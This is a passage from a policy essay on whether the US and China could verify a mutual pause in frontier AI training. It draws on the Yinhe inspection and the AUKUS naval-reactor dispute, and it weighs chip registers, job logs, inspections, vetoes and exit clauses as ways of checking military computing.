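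Investigators may learn more from old evidence as their methods improve. American scientists have been setting off chemical explosions underground to learn what small, muffled nuclear tests look like, and The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported another on 30 September. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that earlier experiments of this kind may have helped American analysts reinterpret the 2020 data, which would explain their new confidence. Seismic records last for decades. Data centres' power records could in principle be re-examined in the same way, but only if someone had kept them.

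Washington has held quiet talks with Beijing about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which quotes *The Wall Street Journal*. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that China first raised the idea of visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. Three days later, China's Foreign Ministry said that such reports did not match the facts, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. China has reason to be careful about such visits. During an earlier period of scientific exchanges, American scientists and intelligence staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur, and the United States later used what they had learned about China's tunnels, according to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2026).

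### The Yinhe

China has also faced a US accusation that an inspection proved wrong. In July 1993 Washington told Beijing that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, was carrying two chemicals used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. Beijing investigated and denied it. The US Navy followed the ship, which waited for weeks in international waters because it could not unload. Saudi Arabia then allowed an inspection in the port of Dammam, with Chinese representatives present and American experts advising the Saudis. By 4 September, six weeks after the accusation, the inspectors had found neither chemical. The United States refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

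Chinese writers still cite the case as an example of American bullying, often alongside the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In a popular version, the Americans also cut off the ship's GPS signal, which persuaded China to build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. There is little public evidence for the GPS story, but its popularity matters because readers conclude from it that China should not depend on systems the United States controls. A pause enforced through American chips or American intelligence would be such a system.

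China could prove its innocence in the *Yinhe* case because the chemicals were either on the ship or not, and inspectors could open the containers. A government falsely accused of secret AI training would have a harder task. The finished model could be anywhere, since a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors who reached the data centre a month after the alleged training would find chips doing permitted work. The accused government could clear itself only with trustworthy records of what the chips had been doing at the time.

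One false alarm in 1993 is too little evidence to judge how often American intelligence is wrong, and the Americans did at least test their claim. But the accusation delayed a Chinese ship and publicly humiliated Beijing, which had been telling the truth. If a gap in China's chip count led to a new accusation, Chinese officials might remember that they received no apology after cooperating.

### Naval reactors and the AUKUS dispute

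In the cases above, governments hid something or disagreed about how to check it. The AUKUS submarine pact instead concerns a written military exemption. It is the closest case of Beijing contesting an exemption that would benefit Washington and an ally.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks their nuclear material. The treaty does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, so Article 14 of the standard inspection agreement lets a country take material out of normal inspection while using it for a permitted military purpose such as propulsion. The clause dates from the early 1970s, and no country has yet completed an arrangement under it.

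In 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The reactors would use weapons-grade uranium, and in 2023 Australia asked the IAEA to negotiate an Article 14 arrangement. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* (2023) is Beijing's fullest case against the plan. It argues that no nuclear-armed state has transferred such reactors and fuel to a country without nuclear weapons, and that inspectors could not rule out that Australia had diverted the uranium to bombs. Under Article 14 the IAEA would know the quantity and composition of the material but could not learn military secrets. China concludes that effective supervision is impossible.

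Much of the Chinese case concerns who may interpret Article 14. China maintains that neither the three partners nor IAEA staff may do so, because member states have traditionally settled the rules for inspections by consensus. It cites a 1978 letter in which the agency's director general told Australia that the governing board had never interpreted the clause, as no country had asked to use it. China also argues that the IAEA's own statute forbids the agency to further any military purpose, and warns that an Australian exemption would open a "Pandora's box" for other countries. Its language later sharpened. In *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, Shen (2026) told a conference on the treaty that a few countries were applying "double standards".

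The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) gives the partners' reply. Britain, speaking for all three, said that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion and that Article 14 exists for exactly this use. It said the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment if the purpose is not weapons and the transfer respects inspection obligations. It also said the arrangement would let inspectors continue to meet their technical objectives and would not bypass the IAEA's board, which would receive it for "appropriate action". Britain added that countries have a right to discuss inspections with the agency in confidence, and accused China of using the agenda to promote a political story. It did not directly answer the argument about the statute and military purposes.

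The partners have the better legal case, since a clause for permitted military uses would be pointless if nobody could invoke it. China's procedural complaint has more substance. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025) contains China's summary of a workshop it held in Vienna, which records concern about a change to the agency's glossary. The old wording said that staff would submit an Article 14 arrangement to the board for "prior approval", while the 2022 edition says that it will be "reported" to the board. The change moved the language away from a vote in which China would take part. Participants generally agreed that the board has the last word, and some pointed out that the glossary has no legal force. Others feared that a special committee of member states, which China's supporters wanted, would become politicised.

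The prediction about other countries has partly come true. PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021) reported the agency's chief as saying that year that AUKUS could set a precedent. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that South Korea formally notified the agency in September 2026 that it wanted to begin talks under Article 14 for submarines of its own. According to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, objected in November that all member states should decide, and the State Department answered that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate. AUKUS is not the only cause, since Brazil began its own submarine programme decades earlier and has also been discussing special procedures with the agency.

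China's motives are mixed. The submarines would strengthen the American position in the Pacific, and China does not have to open the fuel in its own nuclear submarines to inspectors, because the treaty treats it as a nuclear-weapon state. It does not ask for inspections of the US Navy's reactors either. Beijing seems to object less to military exemptions in general than to one that helps its rival and that it had no part in approving. In a two-sided AI pause, China would help write the exemption clause, so it could refuse an exemption or demand an equal one at the start. It would then probably insist on an equal say in interpreting the clause.

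An AI exemption would be harder to contain than the exemption for naval reactor fuel. Australia would have to remove the fuel from a submarine's reactor and process it to break its promise not to build a bomb, whereas exempt training would itself produce the dangerous model. Inspectors could also measure the uranium before it entered the reactor, if the supplier agreed, and account for it again when the submarine retired. Computation leaves no comparable material to account for, and someone could copy a model out of the exempt site without anything going missing.

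China and its opponents have argued about Article 14 at the IAEA since November 2021. The subject had been on the agency's meeting agendas 17 times by April 2025, and the two sides still have not agreed on how to interpret the clause, which is more than 50 years old. A two-year AI pause with a similarly vague military exemption would probably end before the US and Chinese governments agreed on what the exemption allowed.

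## Assurances that could offset the suspicion, and what each would expose

Beijing might accept a pause despite its suspicions if it could check what American agencies were doing. But an inspector who can confirm that a country is complying usually learns other things as well. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's arming to assure its rivals, but not so much that it threatens the country's own security. An inspector who counts missiles at a base, for example, also learns where they are and how soldiers guard them, which would help an enemy in a war. Often no level of access meets both needs, so rivals keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

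No Chinese official has publicly asked for checks at American military computing centres, so we can only infer how far any measure would reassure Beijing. It is easier to judge what each measure would expose.

### Why computing centres are hard to open

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of limiting its military ones. One important property is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell the two kinds of use apart. If they can't, checking compliance takes better spying or more intrusive inspections. The other is integration, which the paper defines as how widely and deeply the armed forces and civilian economy use the technology. Intrusive inspections of a highly integrated technology expose a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

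Missile silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use, while biotechnology is found throughout ordinary industry and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Daley places AI computing between the two. Outsiders can recognise a large data centre, but its chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons programmes.

A military exemption would make it harder to tell permitted computation from forbidden computation, because the same calculation would be legal or illegal depending on the customer. A legal training run for the Pentagon and an illegal one for a company could use identical code on identical machines. They would differ only in the contract, which no measurement of the chips could reveal.

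### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance and let monitors check, but neither has to stop. Daley argues that better monitoring can make even this deal less likely.

Each government limits the data it shares for fear of what the other could learn from it, so its rival can't be sure that it is complying. Better AI tools can help to catch cheating, but they can also extract more secrets from the same data. A series of bare summaries of chip use could show how often a laboratory starts experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers would be in a crisis. Since the other side can store the data, each government must also guess what future AI might find in it. It then guards its data more closely, and its rival asks for more access.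 Opponents at home cite the remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, and they demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access.

Daley warns that this can happen but does not measure how often it does. The strength of the argument depends on the kind of monitoring. An analyst with better software can learn more from a year of detailed power readings, but hardly more from a count of chips. Negotiators worried about Daley's loop would therefore do better with crude measurements wherever those are enough.

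Daley proposes "filterability", under which monitors would collect only the information needed to judge compliance, and the inspected country could verify what they had collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. Daley also wants technical teams to test monitoring tools before negotiators take fixed positions, as a group of scientists did for two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI would require a much faster schedule.

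The two governments would probably value early warning differently. The country that is behind would welcome it, but a country that expects its lead to become decisive has little reason to give up surprise. If Washington thought this way, it would want something substantial in return for opening its computing centres, most obviously access to the PLA's.

### Statements, lists and ceilings

The least intrusive assurance is a public statement that a pause binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. It would expose no secrets, but Beijing would learn little from it because a government that planned to cheat would say the same.

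An assurance could carry somewhat more weight as a statute than as an executive order. Justice Department lawyers have advised that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one, so an order alone would be weak. If Congress banned spending on the training, officials who knowingly paid for it would be breaking the law, and a journalist who uncovered the programme would be exposing a crime. China could offer only a weaker equivalent, a matching Central Military Commission order to the PLA that no Chinese court could enforce against the commission.

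A list of military computing centres would reassure Beijing more. Any large undeclared cluster would then be a breach, so a satellite image of one would be evidence of a violation. The United States would reveal the addresses and rough sizes of its centres. This would expose little about the biggest, since foreign satellites can probably find them already, but more about small classified sites inside bases. Monitoring data can also help an enemy by revealing other capabilities or targets, according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, and a list of AI centres would show an enemy where to bomb.

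The PLA might find a list of large AI centres harder to accept than the Pentagon would. China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, partly because a weaker force benefits when rivals have to guess. The PLA's public purchases suggest that its list would be short, and publishing it would confirm how far behind the PLA is.

A ceiling on exempt computing would address the fear of a written exemption, which a list does not. The equal allowance suggested earlier would give each military 10²⁶ FLOP of training a year, or about 6,400 H100s running at half speed. By the same square-root estimate, an American programme of that size would progress at √(6,400/700,000), or roughly 10 per cent, of a leading company's speed. Over two years it would gain about 2.3 months on a China that had stopped entirely, compared with 19.2 months under an exemption that included contractors. If the PLA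 used its own allowance equally well, the gap would not grow.

Both sides would publish the ceiling, so it would reveal nothing secret. Proving that a military had kept to it would be harder. The simplest way is to limit exempt sites to 6,400 chips and count the chips, but the Pentagon's AI services have well over a million users and need far more chips than that just to run existing models. Each military would therefore need separate centres for running models, and inspectors would have to be sure that nobody was training models there.

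### Counting chips and recording what they do

The MIRI draft treaty contains the most detailed rules for a chip register. Each country would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and the links between them, and update the list every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on it until inspectors had certified their destruction. Beijing could compare the running total with Nvidia's sales, and a gap between the two would be its best early sign of a hidden programme.

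The draft treaty would expose American chip movements as well as the total number of chips. A country must normally give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the treaty's technical body must pass everything relevant to compliance to both governments. If an American agency wanted to send chips to a Pacific base, Beijing would therefore learn of it two weeks ahead. The draft has an exception for emergencies, but Beijing would also learn something from its use during a crisis. The PLA would face the same rule and would have to list its Huawei chips, from which American analysts could estimate how well China's factories were doing.

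Chips that report their own location would expose less. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that proves roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers around the world, so the other side might learn only the region. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. The PLA would also have to trust foreign hardware. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip.

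The operator would have to log every job to show what the chips are doing, because neither a register nor a location signal shows this. To make tampering evident, each log entry could include a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody could alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. Inspectors would then check whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden run.

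The lower the compute limit, the more complete the log must be. A centre with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million. Logs that accounted for 84 per cent of the centre's time would rule out such a run. At MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for 99.8 per cent, which no military centre is likely to achieve.

Logs can be false, so inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded jobs and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". An intelligence agency would have to copy secret documents into a building it shared with China. Alternatively, a small secure processor attached to each AI chip could check the work and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test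 one version in under two years, by which time a two-year pause would be nearly over. Both militaries would also have to accept a device that could, if badly designed, leak their secrets or shut down their computers.

The most promising check for military data centres that only run models may be a limit on the speed of the links between groups of chips. Chips in training must constantly exchange large updates, while chips running a language model mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. An inspector would examine the wiring without seeing the code. One such group of H100s would need about 250 years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so Beijing could be fairly confident that the centre was not training a frontier model. Washington would reveal the layout of the hall and the number of chips,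 but not what analysts were asking the model.

Even with slow cables, the same 128 chips could reach MIRI's much lower ceiling in three months. Researchers are also improving methods of training over slow links, which is one reason the draft would ban that research. Slow cables would suit a Pentagon chatbot centre well, but the nuclear weapons laboratories could not accept them on machines such as El Capitan, because their simulations need fast ones.

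### Letting inspectors in

Resident inspectors live near a site and watch it continuously. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of each other's former missile plants for 13 years, weighing and sometimes x-raying the vehicles that left, but they could not go inside. At a computing centre, inspectors at the gate could count chips as they arrived and meter the power line, but they would not know what the chips were computing. They would also see when shifts changed, how many people worked there and which contractors came, information that a foreign intelligence service would value.

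Scher and colleagues go further and propose continuous checks inside every declared cluster, by inspectors, sealed cameras and sensors. If the technical body could not be sure a site was obeying the rules, the site's AI chips would have to stay off. But the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and acknowledge that different treatment could look unfair.

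The special treatment could also defeat the purpose, since Beijing would have the least physical access to the places it suspects most, and Washington would have the same complaint about the PLA. It would cause less suspicion if each side could claim it for only a few named sites.

Managed access is the usual compromise for inspecting a sensitive site. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of a challenge inspection remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors enter, while the inspectors can ask to see randomly chosen rooms. This works for chemical weapons because inspectors can look for them without seeing what is on the computers. In a search for secret AI training, the computers are the evidence, so a host allowed to switch them off could hide a violation.

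Managed access to an AI site would therefore have to rely on what inspectors can check while the racks are covered. They could count the cabinets, examine the cables, compare past power use with the logs and question staff, all without seeing any data, model or customer's name. At an exempt site, Beijing could confirm that the number of chips matched the declaration, but not that every job was for the military. In return, the PLA would have to let Americans into its computing centres, and China has reason to be wary because Washington used what earlier visitors had learned at Lop Nur.

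### Who can block an inspection

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto over almost everything. They are the first two members of its Executive Council, which takes all positive decisions by consensus. The veto helps the suspicious side in the case of medium-sized training runs, which need approval from both countries' inspectors. The inspectors check on site that the code uses only approved methods, and inspectors from either country can demand changes or refuse approval. They may not remove data or storage devices.

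A second rule, which lets the technical body ask for copies of a model during and after training, creates a serious risk for both governments. Article X requires the body to share all information relevant to compliance with both of them, but Article XIII, on testing models, gives states no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to settle which article takes precedence. If a copy of a Pentagon model reached Beijing, China would gain far more than from any inspection.

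In a challenge inspection, a country can ask to visit any suspected site at short notice, but the visit needs the Council's consent, which the suspected country can veto. If Beijing asked to see the National Security Agency's centre in Utah, Washington could vote no, and the strict terms that follow approval would never apply. These include access within 24 hours, searches of people and vehicles leaving the site, a team that both sides accept, and up to 20 visits a year in each country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

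An accused government could also block the Council from finding that it had broken the agreement, but it could not block protective action by other countries. Article XII lets any country with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project take such action as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military strikes, and the Council reviews it only afterwards. Under the draft, China would therefore need American consent to inspect a US building but not to attack it. This puts strong pressure on a suspected country to accept an inspection, but it is a dangerous way to resolve doubts about chip counts.

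A refusal would be evidence of guilt, though how much depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 50 per cent chance that Washington is guilty, a guilty Washington always refuses, and an innocent Washington refuses half the time to protect other secrets. A refusal would then raise Beijing's estimate only to 67 per cent, or 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25). If managed access protected those secrets well enough that an innocent Washington refused just one time in ten, a refusal would raise the estimate to 91 per cent. Managed access therefore helps even when Washington refuses it, because an innocent government would have had less reason to refuse.

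A fixed number of visits that nobody can veto would be a better rule. New START, the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, entitled each side to 18 inspections a year. Beijing could use a few visits on the American sites that worried it most, and Washington would have to assume that some of them were for spying. The PLA would have to accept the same number of visits to its own bases, without knowing in advance which bases would be inspected. Both countries' armed forces would probably resist this more than any other inspection measure, though it would probably also do the most to reassure their governments.

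### Insiders and exits

Insiders can reveal information that instruments can't detect, such as the purpose of a training run. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors and officials who report violations, as well as their families. It would cancel secrecy agreements that prevent reporting, require countries to offer asylum and safe travel, and treat retaliation as a violation.

This could be the most damaging measure for Washington, because nobody can control what a person chooses to reveal. An American engineer with a security clearance could lawfully describe a classified programme to a body that shares its information with China, an act that US law now treats as a grave crime. The PLA would have to accept the same from its own engineers and let their relatives leave the country. Beijing would probably find that harder than Washington would, and it would gain less, because American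 insiders already talk to journalists. A small joint panel could limit the damage by hearing reports in secret and giving inspectors only the address of the suspected site.

An exit clause with a notice period would expose no secrets, and it would assure Beijing that Washington could not lawfully withdraw one day and start training the next. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members would have time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that had started building a frontier data centre. That is fairly short, since only about a quarter of the 86 agreements Finke cites had a shorter period. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months.

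Four months' notice would cover the three months that China's laboratories might need to restart, as assumed earlier. It would work only if the United States left openly, and a government that wanted a head start would not give notice.

Scher and colleagues would also require a country leaving the agreement to first hand over or disable all its large AI clusters under the other side's supervision, which neither military is likely to accept. This would assure Beijing that the United States could not use its ninefold advantage in chips the day after leaving. But Washington's main insurance against Chinese cheating is its ability to restart quickly with those chips, and it would lose that ability unless it broke the exit rules too.

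### If discovery took four months

With these measures, Beijing might learn of a secret programme much sooner. Under the draft, a government updates its chip register every 90 days, must answer a formal question within five days, and must open a site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. If hidden chips left a visible gap in the first update, inspectors could arrive after about 100 days. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long detection would take if the system works well.

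In the earlier illustration, the expected growth of the American lead was the chance of a secret programme, times its speed, times the months before discovery. With an even chance and two-fifths of race speed, the result falls from 4.8 months to 0.8:

**0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 months**

The restart delay assumed earlier would add 1.5 months, for a total of 2.3 months. An exit clause would not help here, because a party that cheats would not give notice.

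Early discovery should also make cheating less likely. A programme that expected exposure after four months would gain only 1.6 months of progress (0.4 × 4), a small benefit for breaking a treaty with a nuclear power. If this cut the chance of cheating from one in two to one in ten, the expected growth in the American lead would fall to 0.16 months. The pause would then leave China less far behind than the race would if Chinese developers were moving at less than about 99 per cent of American speed, instead of the 80 per cent calculated before. A Chinese planner who believed the two countries were moving at the same speed would still prefer the race on this measure, but only slightly.

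The veto would undo part of this improvement. If there were a one-in-four chance that Washington blocked the visit and China then stayed in the pause for the full two years, the expected growth would be 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 24), or 1.8 months, more than twice the figure for visits that nobody could block.

These figures measure how far China would fall behind, not the risk of losing control of AI. In four months a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model could be copied to a portable drive before any inspector arrived. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Checks during training would reduce that risk much more than a fast inspection afterwards. The two governments would also have to agree beforehand on how to respond to a discovery, because detection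 would protect nobody if they then spent a year arguing about what to do.

Faster discovery does nothing about a written exemption. Beijing would need a ceiling for that, and inspectors who could count the chips.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

Washington and Beijing have agreed on several statements about how armies should use AI, but none of them limits what AI armies may train. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not set out how either government would put this into practice, and in May 2026 CNAS (2026) was still urging the two governments to let experts work out the details. The statement was easy for both sides to accept because neither had to open anything to inspection or give up a weapon.

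In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 other countries supported. Either might still accept a private bargain, because they have since made promises to each other. But having declined a voluntary declaration, they are unlikely to agree quickly to inspections.

The September summit produced something slightly closer to an assurance, a regular dialogue on AI to go with the channel for reporting incidents. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because neither includes enforcement or verification, or changes the balance of AI power. Fujimoto and Benz explain that such measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without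 agreed limits. The channel could later carry other notices, such as a warning that a military centre was about to receive new chips.

American and Chinese experts want to extend these steps to military systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same term to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

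A hotline helps only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and that Beijing may take days to settle on a response. Such a delay could be disastrous during an automated cyberattack but would matter much less in a dispute about a training run, which lasts weeks or months.

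The latest understanding, from the November meeting in Shenzhen, also covers how AI is used. Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how this will work. An army could keep the promise and still train the world's most powerful model, as long as a person approved each major attack. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

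Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could discuss what AI their armed forces may train. China already has an office for the subject, the Foreign Ministry department that handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States has no equivalent and divides the work among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Its most prominent spokesman on AI with China so far has been the Treasury secretary, who has no authority over military computing centres.
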